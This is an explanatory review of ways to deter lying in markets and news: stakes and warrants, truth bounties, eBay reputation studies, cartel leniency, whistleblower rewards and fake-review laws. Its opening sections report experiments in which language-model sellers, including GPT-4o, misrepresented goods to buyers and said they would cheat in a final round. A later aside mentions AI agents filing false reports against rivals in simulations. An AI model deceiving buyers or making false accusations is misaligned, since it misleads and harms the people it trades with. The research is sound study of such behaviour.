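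In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) studied sellers run by language models. Some of the models deceived the human buyers, but stakes limited the deception. According to Boston University's summary, warrants also raised the profits of honest sellers. The study had 250 participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales, almost the same numbers as the working paper, so the two may share data and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

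### A market run entirely by language models

In TruthMarketTwin, Lei and colleagues had ten copies of GPT-4o act as sellers and ten as buyers, and the two groups traded for ten rounds. The table shows averages over five runs of each kind of market.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality items sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| High-quality items sold as high | 216.0 | 364.6 |
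| Low-quality items sold as low | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Misrepresented sales fell by more than two-thirds. Both sides gained, mostly because sellers made many more high-quality items and described them honestly.

But warrants can't have worked here the way the theory describes. The buyers had so much money that they bought every item on offer, with or without a warrant. A seller who cared only about profit would have lied about every item in both markets and left the warrants off. Yet with ratings only, just 13% of sales involved a lie. Perhaps GPT-4o tends not to lie, or perhaps it acted on its instructions, according to which a higher rating might attract more buyers.

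No seller seems to have lost a stake either. In the market with warrants, 364.6 sales at $4, 83 at $1 and 14 lies at $6 add up to $1,625.40, which matches the reported profit with no lost stakes deducted. The buyers' gains include no stakes won. Unless the accounts leave stakes out, the remaining lies went unpunished, presumably because sellers hadn't warranted them. So the sellers became more honest even though the most profitable way to lie was still available. Reading about the penalty may have been enough, much as a warning with no penalty lowered prices among Garra's pricing agents.

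One advantage of warrants over ratings is that a stake matters as much in the last round as in the first. When Lei and colleagues asked sellers in the ratings-only market what they would do in a final round, all of them said they would switch to low quality, much as some eBay sellers cheat before they leave. Sellers in that market also reasoned more about deception in the last three rounds, while sellers in the market with warrants did not.

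Lei and colleagues then posted messages to put the sellers under financial pressure. The table shows how many low-quality items they sold as high.

| Message | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due and you can't cover it | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

In the price war, the advantage of warrants nearly vanished, and results varied so much between runs that the remaining difference could easily be chance. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when pressure reduces the profit from honest sales. But the platform still fixed all the prices, so the sellers were reacting to a message about a price war that didn't change what any choice earned.

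It is also odd that deception in the ratings-only market was so much lower under pressure. Lei and colleagues say in one place that the markets without pressure had a message channel between sellers and in another that they did not, so the first row may differ from the others in more than the pressure. In a separate set of ratings-only runs, sellers listed an average of 131.6 misrepresented items, nearly three times the 45.8 in the main comparison. The results are a reason for further tests of warrants, but they come from five runs per condition and a single model from 2024, and the size of the effect could be very different with other models.

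### Who decides whether a claim is false?

Nobody in these experiments had to work out the truth, because Nichols knew which headlines were false before he began and the market software recorded the quality of every item. A real warrant needs a judge to decide whether the claim is true.

In *Truth Bounties* (Arbel and Gilbert, 2024), a speaker pledges money to back a statement, and anyone can claim the money by bringing evidence that the statement is false. Private arbitrators judge the evidence. Readers can see whether a statement has a bounty, whether anyone has challenged it and who won. The main difference from TruthMarketTwin is that the challenger need not have bought anything. This suits news, because a false story may harm people who never paid for it.

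Nichols prefers juries of randomly chosen users, and cites research in which such juries were about as accurate as experts. A startup called Objection uses AI instead. SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media* reports that anyone can pay at least $2,000 to have Objection's system rule on a claim in the media. This differs from a warrant because the challenger puts up the money and the speaker hasn't volunteered to stake anything. A challenge may expose a false story, but it doesn't show readers whether the speaker was willing to be tested.

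In *Truth Markets and Their Discontents*, Harper and Bambauer (2026) doubt that any judge will satisfy everyone. Retired judges are expensive, many people distrust experts, and once a judge's decisions matter, people will try to pressure or persuade him.

The wording of the claim also matters, as a real dispute shows. In 2021, Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow, offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that data he had presented was unrelated to the 2020 US election. Lindell's contest judges rejected an entry from the software expert Robert Zeidman, but an arbitration panel awarded him the money because the files contained no "packet captures", a format for recorded internet traffic. According to ABA Journal's *MyPillow CEO doesn't have to pay $5M in 'Prove Mike Wrong'*, a federal appeals court overturned the award in July 2025 because the contest rules never mentioned packet captures.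 Law & Crime's *Judge gives engineer one more shot to 'Prove Mike Wrong'* reports that another judge has since sent the case back to the original arbitrators.

The five-million-dollar stake was a weaker signal than its size suggests, because the rules required proof "to a 100% degree of certainty" and the contest's own judges made the first decision. Deterrence depends on *pS*, the probability of losing the stake times its size, so a speaker who can make *p* tiny can safely offer an enormous stake. The terms of a warrant therefore matter as well as its size. "This battery holds at least 85% of its original charge, as measured by any authorised repair shop" is a better claim to stake money on than "like new".

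### False challenges and friendly ones

The chance of winning a stake also attracts people with bad cases. *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) quotes Arbel and Gilbert's proposal to charge challengers a few per cent of the bounty, with a minimum fee. Arbel and Gilbert expect to find the right level by experience, since a low fee lets in weak challenges and a high one keeps out good ones. They also suggest a time limit on challenges, such as a year. A marketplace would need a much shorter limit, because a year is a long time for a phone seller to wait for $100 and the battery will have worn down by then anyway.

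If anyone can challenge a claim, a liar can ask a friend to file the first challenge, win the stake and return it. With a 5% fee, a $100 stake then costs the liar only $5. TruthMarketTwin prevents this by allowing only the buyer to challenge. The buyer could still be the liar's friend, but then nobody has been deceived. For news, the system could keep part of every forfeited stake, though that would also reduce the reward for honest challengers.

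### Rich liars and poor honest sellers

A stake large enough to deter a phone seller may be too small to deter a large company or a political campaign. Nichols proposes setting the stake in proportion to the audience. At one cent per reader, a false claim would put $2 at risk if it went to 200 friends and $20,000 if it went to two million strangers. A larger stake also gives more people a reason to investigate. But someone who expects a lie to win an election may still be willing to lose $20,000, and the warrant could make the lie more convincing until the arbitrators rule.

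Requiring a stake can shut out honest people with little money. If buyers reject claims that have no money staked on them, a seller who can't spare $100 can't sell a good phone for what it is worth. The platform could solve this by holding back $100 of the sale price until the challenge period ends. That doesn't work for a newspaper, which may publish a story without selling it to a particular buyer. Michael Gilbert, Arbel's co-author, suggests that news organisations could instead pay an insurer to cover the bounty.

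Insurance weakens the deterrent because the insurer pays when the publisher lies. Staking can still deter false claims if the insurer charges unreliable publishers more or refuses to cover them. Readers would then rely on the insurer's judgement of the publisher, and the insurer would lose money if it judged badly.

### Claims that nobody can settle

Many misleading statements aren't clearly false. Harper and Bambauer point out that total cancer deaths are rising but age-adjusted deaths are not, so the claim that cancer deaths are rising can be true or false depending on the statistic. "Democracy is doomed" may persuade people even though an arbitrator couldn't test it. A warrant also doesn't deter statements that are true but misleading, like the phone seller's remark about her new screen.

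Supporters can reply that nobody has to warrant an opinion. Van Alstyne argues that a just society is sometimes better off letting lies pass, and a voluntary system allows this. But the system depends on readers distrusting claims that lack a warrant. If they dismissed all such claims, they would also dismiss honest opinions and true claims that are hard to prove. Their distrust would have to be limited to claims that an honest speaker could easily have warranted, such as a battery's capacity.

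Warrants have an advantage over complaint-based penalties for claims that most buyers can't check. Yang and colleagues' penalty works only if enough victims notice the lie, whereas a warrant needs only one challenger with proof. Suppose a face cream's label says "clinically tested", and it costs $500 to find out whether that's true. Someone who thinks the claim has an even chance of being false will investigate if the stake is more than $1,000. A larger stake doesn't help if no evidence could settle the claim.

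### Does anyone want to buy truth?

Harper and Bambauer's most basic objection is that many people who read the news care more about belonging to a group, having their beliefs confirmed or avoiding mental effort than about learning the truth. Gilbert largely agrees. He says truth bounties can't help people who want to hear what they already believe, but could help those who want the truth and can't tell which sources to trust.

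Nichols's experiments give both sides some support. Warrants had no clear effect on how the strongest Democrats and Republicans rated the accuracy of headlines, although they raised moderates' ratings of true headlines. But warrants made both these partisans and moderates more selective about the truth of what they shared. Nichols paid people for true warrants, however. Outside an experiment, that reward has to come from readers who trust warranted claims more, so a speaker whose audience doesn't care whether a claim is warranted has little reason to offer a warrant.

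Publishers may not want to offer bounties either. Harper and Bambauer expect journalists to resist taking on another financial risk while their revenues are shrinking. News stories also change as reporters learn more, so it isn't obvious which version a bounty should cover. Arbel and Gilbert set up a nonprofit, Pledged, to put their idea into practice. Gilbert describes a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which the system is expensive to start and people have to use it before they have any reason to trust it.

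Weak demand for accuracy should be less of a problem for goods than for news. A phone buyer has to use the battery he gets, so he wants an accurate description of it even if he enjoys biased news. In the experiment with scripted sellers, people often chose warranted items despite a 20% higher price. A platform that wants to try warrants could start with facts that buyers care about and a cheap test can settle, such as battery capacity. It could keep the price the same so that honest sellers and their buyers both benefit.

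## What do real marketplaces and reporting laws show?

In most of the experiments on warrants and penalties, researchers could count every lie because they had set up the facts themselves. Outside the laboratory, a platform can count the buyers who complained and a prosecutor can count the firms that confessed, but neither can count the lies that went unnoticed.

This makes real figures hard to interpret. Suppose buyers catch 100 false listings one year and 200 the next, after the platform introduces a new rule. The rule failed if the total number of false listings rose from 1,000 to 2,000, but it worked if the total fell from 1,000 to 400, with buyers now catching half of them instead of a tenth. The complaint records are identical in both cases. To tell them apart, a study needs other evidence, such as a second measure of honesty whose accuracy the new rule didn't affect, or a pattern over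 time that only one explanation would produce.

### What a bad rating costs an eBay seller

In 1996, eBay began letting buyers and sellers rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual sellers over time. Sellers' sales grew by an average of 5% a week before their first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have about 122 a week after four weeks of growth, or 72 after four weeks of decline.

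On eBay, a seller's later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first but hurt sales much less. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the site, and sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average just before leaving.

A seller who plans to abandon her account would behave this way, but so might an honest seller who falls ill, posts parcels late, collects bad ratings and closes her account. The first negative rating may not be what causes the fall in sales that follows it, because whatever annoyed that buyer, such as poorer stock, may also have put off others. Later complaints may come faster because the seller has stopped trying, or because buyers find it easier to complain when somebody else already has.

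### Fear of retaliation

Until 2008, an eBay buyer who left a negative rating risked getting one from the seller in return. This mattered because many buyers also sold things, and because sellers could refuse to deal with buyers who had poor records.

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard*, measured retaliation in eBay's electronics category:

| Who rated first | Buyer's rating of the seller | How often the seller rated the buyer negative or neutral |
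|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Positive | 0.04% |
| Buyer | Negative or neutral | 37% |
| Seller | Positive | 0.05% |
| Seller | Negative or neutral | 8% |

In most of the remaining cases in the second row, the seller left no rating. Of the sellers who did respond to a complaint, 88% left a negative or neutral rating.

The last row suggests that most of these ratings weren't sincere, though some could be, since a sale that goes badly may annoy both sides. When sellers rated first, 92% of those whose buyers later complained had given the buyer a positive rating. Some may not yet have known about the problem, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 8% and 37%.

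Retaliation distorts the record in favour of bad sellers, because good sellers have few complaints to suppress. In the deterrence condition, it lowers *p*, the chance that a seller is caught lying and loses something as a result.

eBay first tried to get around the problem. In May 2007 it added anonymous ratings of one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. Sellers saw only their averages. But the older ratings remained more prominent, and retaliation continued. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers anything but a positive rating.

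The 2008 change is an example of regimentation. eBay couldn't prevent false listings, but it could make retaliation impossible because sellers retaliated through its own feedback forms. The change also stopped sellers from warning each other about dishonest buyers. Airbnb kept ratings in both directions by, as Hui and colleagues describe, hiding each side's review from the other until both have posted one or the deadline has passed.

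### Did sellers become more honest?

The anonymous star ratings provide the second measure such a study needs. Buyers could give honest ratings without fear both before and after May 2008, so a rise in them probably means buyers were getting better service.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users from July 2006 to July 2009, chosen at random from sellers in five categories ranging from laptops to food and wine. eBay displayed each star score as a 12-month average, which moves slowly even if a seller starts behaving differently overnight. The researchers therefore related each score to the share of its ratings that came after the change, and compared each seller with her own earlier record.

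The average score rose by 0.058 from 4.706. Because most sellers had scores close together, this was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who started below the median gained 0.090, and those above it gained 0.032.

The timing suggests that the new rule caused the rise in scores. Scores had been flat before May 2008, and when Klein and colleagues looked only at March to October of that year, they still found a rise of 0.041. A slow trend would not produce such a quick change. To check whether low-scoring sellers were simply recovering from bad luck, they also grouped sellers by their August 2007 scores. The low scorers still improved only after the rule changed.

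But sellers can improve their service without becoming more honest. All four of the star ratings, including those for communication and shipping, followed similar patterns. Klein and colleagues read 470 negative comments from before the change. The most common complaints were poor communication (43%) and items that never arrived (38%), while 18% concerned items that arrived in poor condition. Some of these sellers had surely lied, but others were just slow or careless.

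Hui and colleagues used eBay's own records to examine every electronics sale from July 2007 to July 2009. The share of negative ratings fell by 50%, low star ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%. The fall in negative ratings is the most convincing because the rule made it safer to complain, so complaints should have gone up if sellers had behaved as before.

Neither study had a comparison group, because eBay changed the rule for everyone at once. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that other changes, on eBay or in the wider economy, could explain part of the improvement. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who trades under which rules. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels ran such experiments in *Engineering Trust* (2012) and found that changing how feedback flows between traders can make reputations more accurate, increase trust and make trade more efficient.

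### Better behaviour or different sellers?

Complaints on a platform can fall because sellers improve or because buyers move to better sellers. Suppose a careless seller and a careful seller each make 100 sales. The careless seller gets complaints on 10% of them and the careful one on 2%, for a total of 12. After a new rule, the careless seller makes 50 sales with a 6% complaint rate, and the careful one makes 150, still at 2%, so the total falls to 6. At the old complaint rates, the shift in sales alone would have reduced the total to 8, so it accounts for 4 of the 6 complaints avoided. The careless seller's better behaviour accounts for the other 2.

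Hui and colleagues used this kind of calculation to attribute 49% to 77% of eBay's improvement to weak sellers leaving or selling less. Klein and colleagues attribute essentially all of it to better behaviour, because they found no significant rise in the number of sellers who left.

Hui and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. Klein and colleagues started following their sellers a year before the change, and sellers who have lasted that long are less likely to leave. Sellers can also shrink without leaving, as when a professional trader quits the business but still sells an old phone now and then. When Hui and colleagues applied their method to Klein and colleagues' data, they attributed 48% to 58% of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or shrinking.

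Klein and colleagues' finding on exits is also less firm than it looks. About 1.2% of sellers left each month before the change, and the margin of error allows for a rise of up to a third in that rate. They found no sudden fall in weak sellers' activity either, but their figures show a gradual one. Before the change, sellers with below-median scores received about 39 star ratings a month, with no clear trend. Afterward, that number fell by about 0.6 each month. Growth among the better sellers also stalled, so the economy may be partly responsible for the decline.

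Buyers benefit whether bad sellers reform or good sellers replace them. But if much of the benefit comes from replacement, the platform needs good sellers ready to take over the sales and a way to stop bad ones from returning under new names.

### The complaints that buyers still don't make

Some unhappy buyers still didn't leave negative feedback after retaliation ended. In October 2011, more than three years after the change, eBay's US site had 44 million sales. According to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), 0.39% of them received negative feedback, while buyers opened formal disputes over about 1%. So at least three-fifths of the buyers who opened disputes didn't leave a negative rating.

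Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, argue that complaining is still risky for buyers, because an angry seller can harass them. This is a problem for any penalty that depends on complaints, including the one Yang and colleagues designed. If buyers fear some sellers more than others, the most aggressive sellers will have the best records.

Ratings can also punish people for things outside their control. The American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026) describes how eBay redesigned the badge it gives top-rated sellers. eBay worried that a seller who had followed every rule could lose the old badge because of a courier strike.

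### Adding refunds to ratings

A buyer protection programme refunds buyers if an item doesn't arrive or doesn't match its description. *Reputation and Regulations* (2016) examines what happened when eBay added such a programme to its system of reputation badges. Sellers with a badge had been able to charge more than sellers without one, but the difference shrank afterwards. That makes sense, since a buyer who can get a refund has less need for a trusted seller.

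Sellers' quality rose and more low-quality sellers left, even though the smaller reward for a good reputation could have made sellers careless. *Reputation and Regulations* estimates that the programme increased total welfare, the combined gains of everyone in the market, by 2.9%. The estimate comes from before-and-after data, so it depends on separating the programme's effect from everything else that changed on eBay.

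Evidence from China suggests the opposite. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied the early years of Eachnet, a marketplace similar to eBay. In their model, buyers with more protection are more willing to trust strangers, which attracts sellers who intend to exploit that trust. The sales data fitted this prediction, and buyers' evaluations became less favourable as protection grew stronger.

The effect of a refund on sellers' honesty may depend heavily on who pays for it. If the phone seller has to return the full $240 when her buyer proves that the battery was worn, the refund adds to her expected sanction. If the platform compensates the buyer from its own funds and doesn't recover the money from her, she keeps the $40 she gained by lying, and her next buyer will be less careful. This kind of guarantee can therefore increase the number of lies even if it protects every buyer.

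### How leniency divides a cartel

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree not to compete. Outsiders have trouble proving that the agreement exists, but each member knows about it and may have emails that prove it. Leniency laws are meant to get one member to hand over the evidence. *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Powers Delivers Remarks* defines the American version as complete immunity from criminal prosecution for the first company that reports itself and cooperates. A 1993 revision made immunity automatic for a first applicant that qualifies, so firms no longer had to guess how prosecutors would respond.

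Suppose two firms expect to make another $20 million each from their cartel. If they both stay silent, there is a 10% chance that investigators will convict them anyway, and each would then pay a $50 million fine. A confession ends the cartel at once. The first firm to confess pays nothing, and the other pays the full fine. If both run to the authorities, each has an even chance of arriving first. The table gives one firm's expected result in millions of dollars:

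| Its choice | Rival stays silent | Rival confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 15 | −50 |
| Confess | 0 | −25 |

Without leniency, a firm that confessed would pay $50 million too, so neither would confess. With leniency, there are two equilibria. Both firms can stay silent and earn $15 million, or both can confess. A firm should confess if it thinks its rival is more than 37.5% likely to, so a rumour or a quarrel may be enough to end the cartel.

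Leniency programmes work best when firms already fear detection, so authorities that offer immunity still need to investigate. If the chance of conviction rises from 10% to more than 40%, the firms can no longer expect to gain by staying silent together, and confessing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does.

A leniency programme can make collusion cheaper. Suppose the firms agree to stay silent until an investigation begins and then race to confess. Each expects to pay $25 million in an investigation, instead of the $50 million it would pay without the programme. If investigations are no more common than before, the programme has halved the expected sanction. To strengthen deterrence, it has to more than double the chance that a cartel is investigated.

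### Estimating the number of hidden cartels

After a country introduces leniency, it may discover more cartels because detection has improved or because more firms are colluding. It may discover fewer because firms have stopped colluding or because they hide it better. But the order in which discoveries rise and fall can help distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose ten cartels form each year, they end only when investigators find them, and investigators find a tenth of the existing cartels each year. The number of cartels then settles at 100, with ten discoveries a year. The table shows how discoveries respond to three possible effects of a reform:

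| Effect of the reform | Discoveries in the first year | Discoveries in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Detection doubles | 20 | 10 |
| Half as many cartels form | 10 | 5 |
| Both | 20 | 5 |

A jump in cartel discoveries followed by a fall below the old level suggests that the reform improved both detection and deterrence. Real cartels also break up on their own. Better detection alone would catch some that would otherwise have ended undiscovered, leaving discoveries permanently higher. A long-run fall would therefore be even better evidence of deterrence.

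In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) built a mathematical model of how cartels form and end, and tested its predictions on every US cartel indictment and similar charge over 20 years. The results were consistent with leniency making cartels both easier to detect and less likely to form. This is much better evidence than a count of confessions, but it is still indirect. It depends on the model being right about undetected cartels, and other changes in enforcement during the 1990s could have had similar effects.

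European evidence is less encouraging. *Strategic leniency* reviews 42 cartel cases that the European Commission investigated between 2010 and 2018 and finds that the EU's 2002 leniency reform did not immediately disrupt existing cartels. Since the Commission had uncovered all 42 cartels, these cases can't show whether the reform stopped others from forming.

The same review describes three ways for a firm to exploit leniency. It can punish a partner that has broken the agreement, leave a cartel it no longer wants, or report a cartel that never existed in the hope that its rivals will be fined. The third resembles the false reports AI agents filed against competitors in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. The 42 cases offer some evidence that firms use leniency strategically, but the review calls it indicative rather than conclusive. Filing a false report is risky for a company because the company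 must itself confess to an offence and produce evidence that can survive an investigation.

By the deterrence condition, a cartel that is half as likely to be caught needs a fine twice as large. In *Predictability of DOJ Cartel Fines*, Connor and Miller (2018) studied companies in international cartels that the United States fined between 1996 and March 2010. Fines rose with the economic harm but didn't vary with the chance of detection as this condition requires, so the best-hidden cartels may have been the least deterred.

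### Paying insiders to report fraud

The US False Claims Act offers informants money instead of immunity. It covers people and companies that knowingly make false claims for government money, such as a clinic that bills for treatment it never gave. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf in a *qui tam* suit. The offender owes three times the government's loss plus further penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. If a clinic falsely bills $1 million, it owes at least $3 million, and the employee who exposes it could get $450,000 to $900,000.

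Triple damages alone deter fraud by a clinic that cares only about average profit if the clinic has at least a one-in-three chance of having to pay them. Auditors may rarely catch that large a share of fraud, but rewards give every employee who knows about it a reason to report it. If ten employees know and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

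The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* gives the latest annual figures, for the year that ended in September 2025:

| Measure | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| Settlements and judgments | over $6.8 billion, a record |
| Share from whistleblower suits | over $5.3 billion |
| Share related to health care | over $5.7 billion |
| New whistleblower suits | 1,297, up from 980 a year earlier |
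| Investigations that the government opened | 401 |

These figures show that the law brings in a lot of money, but they don't show whether it reduces fraud. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) explains that the money comes from cases filed over many years, so a record total is weak evidence of how much fraud took place in 2025. According to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026), the total also includes a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The company has appealed, so the government may never receive that money, which is almost a quarter of the total.

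Whistleblower suits produced more than three-quarters of the money, but the government might have discovered some of those frauds anyway. The 32% rise in new suits could reflect more fraud, more willingness to report it, or more people suing on weak evidence in the hope of a reward.

The law gives some protection against that last group. A whistleblower earns nothing unless the government recovers money, so an accusation that fails in court doesn't pay. Similarly, checkers in the token scheme must prove a violation before they collect. The protection is weaker when a case settles, because an innocent company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial. The number of dismissed suits wouldn't measure false accusations, since an honest whistleblower can lose for lack of proof.

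Rewards can also affect when people report. An employee who will get a share of the recovery has a reason to let the fraud grow before suing. The risk that a colleague will sue first is a reason to sue sooner, and cartel members racing to report face a similar pressure.

### Rules against fake reviews

Fake reviews corrupt the information a reputation system depends on. A seller who buys positive reviews can cheat her customers and still have a good rating.

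A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 forbids businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. This includes AI-written reviews. The rule also bans paying for a review on the condition that it be positive or negative. A court can impose a penalty of more than $50,000 for a knowing violation.

If a fake review earns a seller $100, a $50,000 penalty should deter her even if the chance of paying it is only one in 500. But she has to believe that the commission will act and can reach her, which is doubtful if she sells from abroad. In December 2025 the commission sent warning letters to ten companies. A letter carries no penalty, but a company that has received one will find it harder to claim later that a violation was accidental.

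Britain puts more of the burden on platforms. Since April 2025, its consumer law has banned fake reviews and required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. The law therefore gives platforms, which have the data, a reason to check reviews. In June 2025 Amazon promised the regulator that it would improve its detection of fake reviews and penalise the businesses and users behind them.

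Warning letters and promises don't measure how many fake reviews remain. If a platform deletes twice as many as last year, its filters may have improved or sellers may have bought twice as many. A researcher could get a count that doesn't depend on the filters by joining the online groups where sellers recruit reviewers and recording which products the sellers want reviewed. Comparing those products on British and foreign sites, before and after April 2025, would help separate the effect of the law from changes that happened everywhere.
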